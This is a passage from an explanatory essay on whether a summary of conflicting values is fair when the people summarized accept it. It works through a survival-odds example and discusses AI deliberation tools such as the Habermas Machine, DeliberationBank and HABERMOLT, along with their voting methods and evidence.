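# Judging a summary of conflicting values by whether the people summarized accept it

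## What the endorsement criterion says and why it is used

When people disagree about values, someone often has to summarize what they think as a group. This may be a civil servant after a public consultation, a mediator in a dispute or, increasingly, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). Under the endorsement criterion, such a summary is fair if the people whose views it covers accept it as representing them. The people summarized, rather than an outside reader, judge the summary, which makes the criterion attractive where no outside reader has a good claim to be neutral.

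Take a question that the developer of an AI assistant might have to settle. A seriously ill user asks the assistant about the side effects of a treatment. Should the assistant also tell the user the odds of survival, which the user has not asked about? Suppose the developer collects twenty short answers from patients, relatives and clinicians. Nine people want the assistant to give the odds unasked, because silence takes decisions away from someone who may have little time left to make them. Seven want it to give the odds only on request, because people have a right not to know. The remaining four want the assistant to ask first whether the user would like to hear them. Here are two possible summaries:

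> Most people want the assistant to be honest and bring up survival odds, though some worry about distress.

> Most people oppose forcing survival figures on users who have not asked, though some value openness.

Both counts are correct. Thirteen of the twenty (nine plus four) want the assistant to bring the subject up, and eleven of the twenty (seven plus four) do not want it to state the figures unasked. The writer can count the four who would ask first in either majority. Wording also slants each version. "Honest" implies that the seven recommend dishonesty, "forcing" makes the nine sound coercive, and "worry about distress" presents a claim about a right as a feeling. Each version puts the disfavoured view in a subordinate clause. A writer who tried to avoid all this by giving every view one sentence of equal length would still be making a choice, because four people would get as much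 space as nine.

An expert could not easily settle which version is fair. An oncologist would catch a wrong survival figure, but oncologists also have professional views about disclosure, which is the matter in dispute. A model acting as judge can also be biased, in ways that are harder to see. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a model trained to predict people's preferences may be less accurate for people unlike those who supplied its training data, and for people who write most naturally in non-standard English. They also doubt that anyone can easily rule out errors that subtly bias the output. They note that it is already hard to check whether a statement combining a thousand opinions relies on some that nobody gave.

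In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy in August 2026, Beth Simone Noveck similarly argues that each act of compression in a government consultation determines what becomes visible and what disappears. She proposes, among other standards, that the people represented should be able to contest the result. The endorsement criterion is stricter because it requires those people to accept the summary, while a right to contest protects only those who notice a problem and speak up.

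A *contributor* is a person whose stated view is among those the summary covers, and an *endorsement* is a contributor's recorded acceptance of a summary. A *draft* is a candidate summary given to contributors, or to a model that predicts how they would rate it. The model's estimate is a *predicted endorsement*. A *camp* is a set of contributors who hold similar views on the issue or tend to vote alike. Anyone who reports endorsements has to state which question the contributors answered, because one of the seven might truthfully answer no to "Does this represent your view?" and yes to "Does this represent the group?" about the same draft.

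### Acceptance as what makes a summary fair, or as evidence that it is

The criterion has two readings, and a distinction the political philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* separates them well. The entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* illustrates it with a lottery and a criminal trial. No particular person ought to win a lottery, so any result is just if the organizers conduct the draw fairly. Rawls calls this *pure* procedural justice. A trial is an example of *imperfect* procedural justice because there is a right outcome independent of the procedure (the guilty convicted, the innocent acquitted), but no set of rules guarantees that a court will reach it.

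The endorsement criterion can be read in two ways. On the constitutive reading, the contributors' acceptance makes the summary fair, as a fair lottery makes its result fair, so they cannot be mistaken about its fairness. On the evidential reading, a summary can be fair or unfair whatever the contributors decide, and their acceptance is good but fallible evidence that it is fair, much as a trial's verdict is evidence of guilt or innocence.

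Rawls also describes a case in which a procedure is sure to produce the just outcome. One person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, so each gets at least half by her own estimation. The cutter has a reason to cut evenly, because otherwise she is left with the smaller piece. With a summary, each person also judges her own share, but the writer usually loses nothing by slanting it.

The two readings lead to different verdicts when a contributor accepts a summary that misreports her. Suppose one of the four, a hospice nurse, wrote that the assistant should ask first and, if the user declines, never raise the subject again. The draft describes her group as wanting the assistant to "share the odds gently", and she accepts it. On the evidential reading, the procedure has produced the wrong result. Anyone who compares the draft with her original answer can see the mistake, and the writer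 should correct it even though she accepted the draft. On the constitutive reading, the draft is fair to her even though it differs from what she wrote, because she is the judge of whether the difference matters.

The constitutive reading applies only when the procedure is carried out properly. According to *Crime Stories* (2004), an article on criminal trials, Rawls's own example of pure procedural justice is a transparent system of betting, in which people wager voluntarily and know the probabilities. The nurse's acceptance doesn't count if she skimmed the draft at the end of a shift or felt unable to refuse. If she read it carefully and was free to say no, a defender of this reading has no grounds to object on her behalf.

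One of the seven might also reject an accurate sentence because his position looks harsh in plain words. The sentence is then unfair to him under the constitutive reading, but the evidential reading allows that he may be mistaken.

Neither reading seems right for everything a summary does. There is usually a record of what each contributor wrote, and a draft either matches it or does not, so the evidential reading is persuasive for accuracy. For emphasis, it is far from clear that any fact, independent of what the twenty people would accept, determines how many words the "ask first" view deserves. Fair emphasis may simply be emphasis they accept. A sensible practice is to keep the original answers and show each contributor her own beside the draft, so that her acceptance is at least informed.

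### Older forms of the idea

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who turned to peace research, proposed a version of the test for debates between opponents. He had it partly from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. As Rapoport (1978), in *Three Modes of Conflict*, put the rule, a debater may not present his own case until he has stated the opponent's case to the opponent's satisfaction. Someone asks the opponent, "Has your side been presented well?" If the answer is no, the debater tries again, and keeps trying until he gets a yes. What counts is the opponent's feeling that the debater has understood him completely. The debater's own confidence does not count, and neither does agreement. The debater must then also name the conditions under which the opposing view would be justified. (White is black, in Rapoport's example, if one is talking about a photographic negative.)

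Rapoport was confident that opponents would accept the summary, because people must agree with their own arguments when someone presents them well. That is true only of opponents who answer sincerely. One who would rather not hear the other side could keep rejecting summaries indefinitely. In his reply, *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), Marshall K. Wood of the National Planning Association in Washington accepted the principles for conflicts between individuals, but said they were difficult to apply even in favourable circumstances. As proof, he pointed to the gap between Rapoport's precepts and Rapoport's own comments on Wood's work in the same journal issue.

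Summarizing a group differs from Rapoport's debate in two ways. First, his debaters address each other, and he expressly excluded courtroom and parliamentary arguments, which speakers direct at third parties. A summary typically goes to a third party, such as the developer in the example, so contributors have a reason to care how it will influence that reader. Second, each side in a debate judges only a statement of its own view. A summary has to cover all the views in one text, and a contributor who finds her own position stated perfectly may still object to how much space someone else's gets. When no single text will satisfy everyone, one alternative is a *slate*, a small set of statements that together represent a population, with each statement representing part of it.

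Social scientists who work from interviews use a form of this test called member checking. They return preliminary findings to the participants to review, clarify or correct. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* recommends it as a way to reduce the researcher's bias, which is also the main argument for the endorsement criterion. Researchers disagree about the value of member checking, as Lane and Bourdo (2026) describe in *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility" in 1985, but Janice Morse advised against it in 2015. She argued that when the researcher and participant disagree, the researcher's background in theory "must outrank the participant as a judge of the analysis", a position the sociologist Howard Becker had taken before her.

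Morse has a point about analysis, since a researcher can correctly explain people's conduct in terms they dislike. The point is much weaker against a summary of values, because the twenty contributors only have to say whether the text states their views, not assess a theory of why they hold them.

Other objections carry over more easily. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* says that participants are often poorly placed to judge findings that researchers have anonymized, aggregated and stripped of context. The hospice nurse can recognize her own opinion in a draft, but she can't tell whether its claim about "most people" is true. *The intersection between logical empiricism and qualitative nursing research* raises the more radical objection that participants' perspectives change, so there may be no stable truth for them to confirm. This is also a practical problem.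 Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after an AI system mediated their discussion. A contributor who accepts the final statement may no longer hold the view she wrote down at the start, in which case a mismatch between the two texts is weak evidence that anyone misreported her.

Lane and Bourdo's experience shows how little evidence such checks can provide. Lane spent nine months observing an elementary school where Bourdo was principal. He sent participants individual write-ups, usually more than twenty pages long, and did not often hear back. He admits that he secretly hopes people will decline to read them. Only Bourdo asked for the full case study. She found minor mistakes and omissions but judged the whole accurate, even though it described teachers who found her leadership intimidating. Her judgment counts in the study's favour because she had reason to object.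 The teachers on the other side of the conflict did not check the full account, and we cannot tell from their silence whether they would have accepted it, so an endorsement has to be a *recorded* acceptance.

In political theory, Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) applies a related test to people who speak for others. Saward treats representation as a claim, made to an audience, that a person or body stands for a group. Elections can back such a claim, but campaigners and celebrities make them too. On his account, a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the constituency it concerns accepts it over time, under conditions that allow people to judge freely. A summary can be seen as such a claim, with the contributors as its constituency and the developer as its audience. It does not become legitimate just because the developer finds it clear and useful. Saward also holds that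 claims help to create the groups they describe. The four people who would ask first gave separate answers, and they became a "middle group" only when a writer put them in one sentence.

### Three present-day systems, and three ways to pass without being fair

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts group statements from people's written opinions and chooses which to show them based on predicted endorsement. The participants then rank and criticize these statements, so of the three systems, this one comes closest to applying the criterion directly.

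Polis is open-source software for large consultations, including some on digital policy in Taiwan. Participants write short comments and vote on one another's. According to Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023), the software groups participants by voting pattern and shows how much support each comment has in each group, so people endorse single comments and never a summary of the whole.

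Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users propose notes that correct a post or add context, and publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This is an example of *bridging*, which means scoring a text by its acceptance among people who usually disagree rather than by its total acceptance. However, Community Notes raters are not judging an account of their own views.

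In any such system a summary can collect enough endorsements to pass and still be unfair. There are three main ways this happens:

- *Majority-only acceptance*: a summary passes because the larger camp accepts it while a smaller camp rejects it.
- *Blandness*: contributors accept a summary because it says too little for anyone to object to.
- *Strategic endorsement*: contributors give or withhold acceptance contrary to their real judgement in order to change the result.

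## Drafting, rating and revising a summary

The Habermas Machine is the most complete example of writing a summary and taking it back to the people it covers. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatize the National Health Service. They designed the system to act like a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute privately before proposing something they might all accept. Contributors write, rate and criticize alone, and they learn what the rest of the group thinks only from the drafts.

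### The procedure

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each contributor gets five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, typically a position and a reason for it.
2. The system produces several drafts. Contributors rate how strongly they endorse each one, rate the quality of its argument separately, and rank the drafts by how far they agree with them.
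3. The system combines the rankings in an election and returns the winning draft to the group.
4. Each contributor privately writes a critique of that draft.
5. The system produces revised drafts from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Contributors rate and rank these too, and a second election picks a winner.
6. Contributors choose between the two winners, the original and the revised.

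Steps 2 and 5 use two language models. Both are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in 2022, and the researchers trained them further on data from earlier participants. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate drafts. Its extra training used statements that earlier groups had rated high in quality.

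The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is a *reward model*, which outputs a score instead of text. Given one contributor's opinion and one draft, it estimates how much that contributor would agree with the draft, so its score is a predicted endorsement. The researchers trained it on real rankings, which they first broke into pairs. Someone who ranked three drafts in the order A, B, C preferred A to B, A to C and B to C. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula in which a person prefers A to B with probability

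e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two drafts. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Training of this kind therefore teaches the model which of two drafts a person would like better, and leaves open whether she would accept either of them. (The training also drew on whether participants had rated a statement's quality as high or low, but people can think a text well argued and still disagree with it.)

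With five contributors and 16 drafts, the reward model produces 80 scores, which the system turns into five predicted rankings. It then runs a simulated election with those rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the whole process for each further draft that the contributors will see, and the contributors then vote on the winners. Citing experiments that removed parts of the system, Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed highly.

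Contributors never see the drafts that the reward model ranks low, so they can reject a bad draft that reaches them but can't correct the model's mistake when it ranks a good draft low.

### Choosing a draft by election

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, a rule for combining rankings that compares the candidates in pairs. Suppose the twenty people in the survival-odds example rank three drafts. Each draft covers every view but emphasizes one: *Tell* (give the odds unasked), *Request* (give them only on request) or *Ask* (ask first whether the user wants to hear them).

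| Contributors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Tell | Ask | Request |
| 7 | Request | Ask | Tell |
| 2 | Ask | Tell | Request |
| 2 | Ask | Request | Tell |

Eleven people prefer Ask to Tell, and nine prefer Tell. Ask also beats Request by 13 to 7. Ask wins because it beats each of the others head to head. Counting only first choices would have elected Tell with nine votes and put Ask last with four.

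Sometimes no draft beats all the others. If the seven had ranked Request, Tell, Ask, and all four of the "ask first" people had ranked Ask, Request, Tell, then Tell would beat Ask by 16 to 4, Ask would beat Request by 13 to 7, and Request would beat Tell by 11 to 9. The Schulze method resolves such a circle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from Tell to Request through Ask has a strength of 13, the smaller of 16 and 13. Request beats Tell directly with a strength of 11, so Tell finishes ahead of Request. The same method puts Tell ahead of Ask (16 against 11), so Tell wins, even though eleven of the twenty people prefer Request to Tell.

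The method also handles near-duplicates, which matters when a language model writes 16 drafts from the same few opinions. If only first choices counted, a second draft almost identical to Tell could split Tell's nine votes five to four, and Request would win with seven. Under the Schulze method, the extra copy doesn't change the result in the table, because Ask beats both versions of Tell.

A system could instead add up the predicted scores. Researchers tried this in a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine, with formulas that ranged from counting everyone's score equally to counting only the score of the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues (2026) object that adding scores assumes the strength of different people's feelings can be compared directly, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid the first problem and reduce the second, but they leave out information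 needed to apply the endorsement criterion. A ranking looks the same whether a contributor is happy with all the drafts or can't stand any of them, and some draft wins in either case.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 six-person groups (439 people in the end) and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were amateurs who received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay by writing drafts that the group preferred. In each round, the group compared one draft by the mediator with one by the machine. The experiment had no critique phase, so it tested only drafting.

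Participants preferred the machine's draft 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's drafts more strongly. The odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for the machine's drafts as for the mediator's. The machine's drafts were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but the machine still led in endorsement after the researchers corrected for length. This is a modest advantage over people who had never done the job before. A professional mediator might have done better, and would have wanted to talk to the group.

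The researchers also showed the drafts to 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions. These raters found the machine's drafts clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistically reliable difference in whether the drafts summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher, but the detailed results on the direct question about a fair summary do not support that.

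One explanation for the mismatch between contributors and outsiders is that contributors can detect something about fairness that outsiders miss, as the endorsement criterion supposes. But contributors may also have preferred the machine's drafts because they were better written, in which case we learn little about fairness from the 56%.

The evidence on critiques is stronger. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, contributors chose the revised draft over the original in 68%, 64% and 66% of final choices. Another experiment, with 245 people in 50 groups, tested whether people favoured the revised text simply because they saw it later or had just spent effort on criticizing the first one. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the drafts they then ranked came from a version of the system that had not been given them. Contributors still ranked the drafts that drew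 on their critiques higher, even after a correction for length. So the content of the critiques improved the drafts in the contributors' own judgement. For anyone running this kind of procedure by hand, the study's most useful finding is probably that a round of written objections is worth the extra time.

Most of these participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies, selected to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. This virtual assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, including Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier groups, and contributors again preferred the revised drafts. The assembly did not hear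 from experts or spend time establishing facts, as real citizens' assemblies normally do.

### A preference is not an acceptance rate

None of these percentages measures how many contributors accepted a summary. Suppose all five members of a group rate the first draft "disagree" and the revised draft "somewhat disagree". The revised draft would get 100% in the final choice even though nobody endorsed it. A draft could also lose 44 to 56 when everyone in the group would have been content with it.

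Applying the endorsement criterion requires the ratings from steps 2 and 5, which participants gave on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers describe endorsement as high, but the article presents the ratings in charts and statistical comparisons between kinds of draft, and its text doesn't give the percentage of contributors who agreed with the final statement. The nearest figure comes from a survey at the end of each round, in which contributors said about two thirds of the time that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That is impressive for a text written on behalf of five people, but it is only a comparison, and contributors who preferred their own words may still have found the group statement perfectly acceptable. The survey also measured their views at the end of the round, which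 sometimes differed from their views at the start.

Contributors were asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", so the ratings measure agreement, not representation. Even a study that measured acceptance properly should report the distribution within groups as well as the average. Suppose contributors are in groups of five, and 80% of them accept the summary of their own group. Everyone may have accepted it in four groups out of five and no one in the fifth, or one person in every group may have refused. If a fair summary is one that all its contributors accept, four summaries in five are fair in the first case and none are in the second.

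The results are also dated. The researchers collected the data between January and August 2023, with a model that was already a year old. They found evidence that their system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they prompted without further training, but this may not hold for the models of 2026. A current model would very likely write better drafts, but we can't infer from the 56% how much better they would be, or whether contributors would accept more of them.

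In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design puts too much weight on agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to producing and evaluating opinions. He also points out that a language model generated the questions, and that the designers then removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. Groups that discuss vetted questions probably find it easier to accept a common text than groups in a bitter dispute would, so the reported endorsement may overstate how well the machine would do in such a dispute.

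His complaint about privacy is fair if the aim is democratic deliberation, where people are supposed to answer one another's arguments. Privacy is an advantage in an endorsement test, because a contributor who rates a draft alone is under no pressure from the person sitting next to her. But she has to trust the draft's account of what the others think.

### Whether a prediction can replace the rating

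The procedure above takes time because every contributor has to read several drafts, write a critique and then read several more. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five but suggest that the method could extend to hundreds of people, since newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. With groups that large, organizers may be tempted to let the reward model do the final rating too, so that contributors would write their opinions once and the model would estimate whether they accept the result.

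A dataset called DeliberationBank shows how well such estimates work. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers chose ten questions, from tariffs and refugee policy to tipping and internet influencers, and collected 300 opinions on each from people in the United States. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. To judge the summaries, the researchers recruited 4,500 more people. Each of them first wrote an opinion of her own and then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

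- how far it reflected her perspective (representativeness);
- how much useful information it gave;
- how balanced it was;
- whether she would approve of policymakers using it.

She also compared the summary with a second one on the same four points.

The researchers then gave language models the same material, including the rater's written opinion, and asked them to predict her ratings. They measured success by correlation, which is 1 when predictions and ratings move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. No general-purpose model exceeded 0.4 on any dimension. When the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness by one measure but did much worse on informativeness.

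They also trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human ratings. This small model takes about 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most of the general models took more than eight. Its overall correlation with ratings not used in its training was about 0.48, the highest of any model they tried. The table gives rank correlations, which are based on the order of the ratings.

| | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
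|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with five examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Trained judge, familiar questions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Trained judge, new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

With a correlation of 0.48, the judge can tell which of two randomly chosen raters gave the higher rating only about two times in three, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right half the time. This accuracy might be enough to discard the worst of 16 drafts, but it is nowhere near enough to record that a particular hospice nurse has accepted a particular text.

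The bottom row is more worrying because the judge was only slightly better than chance on two questions that were not in the training data, about phones in schools and flexible working. A larger model, GPT-4.1, also lost most of its accuracy on these questions after the same training. A consultation nearly always concerns a question on which nobody has yet collected thousands of ratings, so this row is the better guide to how a predictor would perform in practice. The organizers could train a predictor on ratings of the new question, but collecting those ratings would already require asking people.

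There are three reasons not to judge the predictors too harshly on these figures. First, the raters were not the people summarized. A woman whose opinion was never in the input may correctly say that the summary fails to reflect it, and a predictor has to guess how she will react to that. Second, each rater judged her summary only once, so we don't know how consistent her ratings would be. If people's own ratings vary from day to day, no predictor can reach 1. Third, the study tested models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken in many other tasks. But size alone did not help here. The small trained judge beat much larger general models, and the small reward model in the Habermas Machine likewise seems to have beaten Gemini 1.5 Pro. Predicting how a particular person will react to a summary of her values may depend less on general ability than on data about people like her.

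Predictions do better at the coarser task of ranking the models that write the summaries. The judge's quality ranking of five models correlated with the human ranking at 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representativeness. This is weak evidence, because with only five models a random ranking would reach 0.60 or higher more than one time in six. Still, it suggests that predicted endorsement could reasonably be used to choose which system writes the drafts, before anyone asks the contributors about them.

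### Uneven errors

The size of the average error matters, but so does whose ratings the model gets wrong. Many errors will cancel out in a large group if they are spread randomly across contributors, but not if they fall mainly on one camp, however many people take part.

In the election among the twenty, two wrong predictions are enough to change the winner. Ask beat Tell by 11 to 9. If the system runs the same election on predicted rankings, the reward model might get eighteen of the twenty exactly right and make errors only on two members of the "ask first" camp, who ranked Ask first and Tell second. It reverses those two drafts, perhaps because most of the people in its training data who mentioned honesty also wanted the assistant to speak up unasked. Tell then beats both Ask and Request by 11 to 9 and wins, so the "ask first" camp loses its preferred draft even though the model predicted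 90% of the rankings correctly.

Tessler and colleagues cite the equal weight of every vote in the simulated election as a reason to consider the system fair. But contributors may still have unequal influence, because each vote is a ranking predicted by the model, and a bad prediction counts a contributor's vote toward preferences they don't hold. This is most likely to happen to people unlike those who supplied the training data.

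Predicted endorsement thus brings back the outside judge that asking contributors was meant to replace. Its bias is also harder to spot than when a single model openly acts as judge, because the output looks like a vote. A developer who reads "17 of 20 contributors endorse this summary" will assume that somebody asked the contributors.

DeliberationBank shows how hard it is to check for this kind of bias without real ratings. It tested whether summaries neglect unusual opinions by using DeliberationJudge to score how well each opinion was represented. Opinions that stood out from the rest scored about 0.04 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, across all ten questions, while random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001. The gap is real, but it has two possible causes. The summaries may have left the unusual opinions out, or the judge may underrate summaries when given an unusual opinion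 because its training data contained few like it. Finding out which is true would require ratings from the people who held those opinions.

An organizer who wants to use predicted rankings can check them against the real rankings that the Habermas Machine already collects for every draft it shows. The organizer should make this comparison separately for each camp and, where numbers allow, for people who write in a second language. The real rankings cover only drafts that the reward model favoured, so the system could also occasionally show contributors a draft chosen at random from those the model ranked low. If one camp regularly likes those drafts, the model is misjudging that camp.

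Predictions should not count as endorsements of the final summary. If there are too many contributors to ask, a random sample of them can rate the text. The margin of error is known for a hundred real answers but not for ten thousand predicted ones.

### Agents that write and rank for absent users

Some designers have gone further and replaced the contributor's opinion as well as her rating. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people who are not there. An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It can then join discussions by itself, where it writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose its own draft, and ranks all the drafts. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method. It borrows this method from the Habermas Machine, but people no longer rate the drafts themselves, which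 is the feature that makes the original relevant here.

Low and colleagues looked at 766 opinions that agents had written unaided. On a measure of how alike two texts are, where 1 is the highest score, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745. When the agent interviewed its user about the topic first, the average was 0.649, though this comes from only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced equally similar texts. The researchers think the opinions may reflect the models' own assumptions about a topic rather than what the agents know about their users. If so, there will be plenty of agreement in an election among such agents, but some of it will come from the models rather than the people.

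The platform also shows how much a predicted endorsement can depend on which model makes the prediction. To compare ten ways of producing a common statement, Low and colleagues had two language models, rather than the users themselves, judge which statement would represent each user better, based on the user's profile and opinion. One method simply told a model to write something specific. One judge chose this method's statements over a plain baseline in 26% of the cases it could decide, and the other chose them in 87%. The researchers conclude that agents do not recognize the specific statements as theirs, but that conclusion fits only the first judge's choices.

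Users can edit or withdraw anything their agents have written. Every week the platform emails each user one of their agent's recent actions to review, usually the one that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own service, eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may have ignored the emails, and their silence is as hard to interpret as that of Lane's participants. An uncorrected ranking is therefore an agent's prediction that the user may not have checked.

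## What to ask contributors, and when

An organizer who asks contributors to endorse a summary could mean any of three questions:

- Do you agree with this text? (the *agreement question*)
- Does it state your own view correctly? (the *own-view question*)
- Is it fair to everyone, including the people you oppose? (the *fairness question*)

One person can answer them differently. Take a widower among the seven people who want the assistant to give survival odds only on request. He wrote that his wife had told the hospital she wanted no figures, and a doctor gave them to her anyway. Whether to know was her decision, so the assistant should wait until the user asks. Here are three drafts he might receive:

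> A. The assistant should wait until the user asks for survival odds, because people have a right not to know. A few contributors disagree.

> B. The assistant should wait until the user asks, because survival figures are distressing and often wrong for the individual.

> C. Nine contributors want the assistant to volunteer the odds, so that people with little time left can decide how to use it. Seven want it to wait for a request, because people have a right not to know. Four want it to ask first.

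| Draft | Does he agree? | Is his own view correct? | Is it fair to everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Hard to say | Yes | Yes |

He agrees with draft A and recognizes his own reason in it. If he is honest, he will admit that thirteen people out of twenty are not "a few", and that the draft leaves out their reasons. He may agree with every word of draft B, since he also thinks the figures are distressing and often wrong. But his argument was about a right, and a developer who read draft B might conclude that more accurate figures, delivered gently, would satisfy him. Draft C contains no recommendation, so he could answer the agreement question with yes because the report is accurate, or with no because it doesn't recommend that the assistant wait, which is what he wants.

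The questions also require different knowledge. The widower is the best judge of whether a draft states his own view. He needs to know what the other nineteen wrote to judge whether it is fair. If he has seen only draft A, he cannot tell that "a few" means thirteen. The agreement question requires only his opinion, so it is the easiest to ask but the least informative about fairness.

Asking contributors whether the summary represents their own view directly tests what the endorsement criterion requires, and asking whether the summary is fair extends the test to the rest of the text. The criterion does not require agreement.

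### Agreement as a stand-in for fairness

Participants in the Habermas Machine study rated how much they agreed with each draft and, separately, the quality of its argument. Tessler and colleagues found that the machine outperformed the human mediators by somewhat more on quality than on agreement, but neither rating measured fairness.

We can infer fairness from agreement only if people refuse to agree with unfair texts. That is plausible when the text is unfair to them, but much less so when it is unfair to their opponents, as the widower's reaction to draft A shows.

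The machine's drafts won more agreement than the mediators', but outside raters with no stake in the matter saw no significant difference between them in fairness, coverage of the minority view, or how polarizing they were. If agreement tracked fairness, we would expect the raters to have found the machine's drafts fairer. They did think the machine's drafts captured the majority's perspective better, which may explain the pattern. Most members of a divided group belong to its majority, so a better statement of the majority's view will raise average agreement without making the text any fairer.

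The difference in capturing the majority's perspective only just reached statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a slightly smaller difference in fairness. The raters were also comparing the machine with amateur mediators, and both may have written fair summaries. The null result on fairness therefore doesn't show that the machine's drafts were unfair, but it does mean we can't take their higher agreement ratings as a sign that they were fairer. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the machine represented majority and minority fairly, but they base this on an analysis of the texts, not on answers to a fairness question.

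Tessler and colleagues (2024) reply to the objection that agreement is the wrong goal. They say a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions instead of a single view. Participants may then endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a form of "settled disagreement", even though it does not fully match what they think. They share an accepted account of where everyone stands, which they can use in later discussions.

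People may well endorse a text like draft C for this reason, and if many participants did so, the agreement ratings partly measured fairness. But the wording "do you personally agree with this statement?" doesn't suggest that reading, and we can't tell from the ratings how many people adopted it. Two contributors might both tick "agree" under the same draft, one because she shares its conclusion and the other because he considers it a decent record of a dispute. Asking about agreement and fairness separately would have distinguished them.

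### What two other studies asked

DeliberationBank has no agreement question. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the item closest to the own-view question is whether the summary reflects the rater's perspective. But the raters were not the people summarized, so a low score may mean only that no contributor held a view similar to the rater's.

The closest item to the fairness question is "Does the summary present a balanced and unbiased view of the issue?", but balance on an issue is different from fairness to a group. If eighteen of twenty contributors want the assistant to volunteer the odds, a summary that gives both sides equal weight will misrepresent the group.

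Raters also said whether they would approve of policymakers using the summary. This amounts to asking permission, which may be what the developer most needs. But contributors could give permission for a flawed summary either because it is good enough or because it favours their side, so their answer should not be the only test of the summary.

The second study concerned decisions rather than summaries. Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a result as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested ways to increase it among 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic applicants. The researchers had arranged in advance for each participant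 to then see a decision that went against their position, because people examine the fairness of a process most closely when they lose.

About half the participants had first taken a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half explored a chart that placed other people by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who used the chart had to open three profiles, one each from the low, middle and high ranges of predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the interview, the chart, both or neither so they could estimate the effect of each activity separately.

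They measured trust in the process, willingness to comply with the decision, understanding of how it was reached, and feeling heard. The interview and the chart affected these measures differently. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on trust. The chart raised understanding by 0.77 and trust by 0.71, but had smaller and less certain effects on willingness to comply (0.34) and feeling heard (0.29). A single question about acceptance would not have shown these differences.

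The 0.71 effect on trust applies to people who had not been interviewed. For interviewed participants, the effect in the researchers' model was 0.53 lower, or about 0.18. They most resemble the contributors to a summary, because the chart included their own words. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost. Contributors who put effort into their answers may be similarly hard to satisfy.

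The results also show that people can trust a process more without good reason. To make each fixed decision believable, the researchers chose which profiles a participant saw, so that average support on the chart matched the result. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had picked them to fit the result. This complicates the advice to show contributors their original answers beside a draft. Doing so helps them check what the draft reports about them, but may also make them trust the rest too much.

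| Study | What people rated | Closest question |
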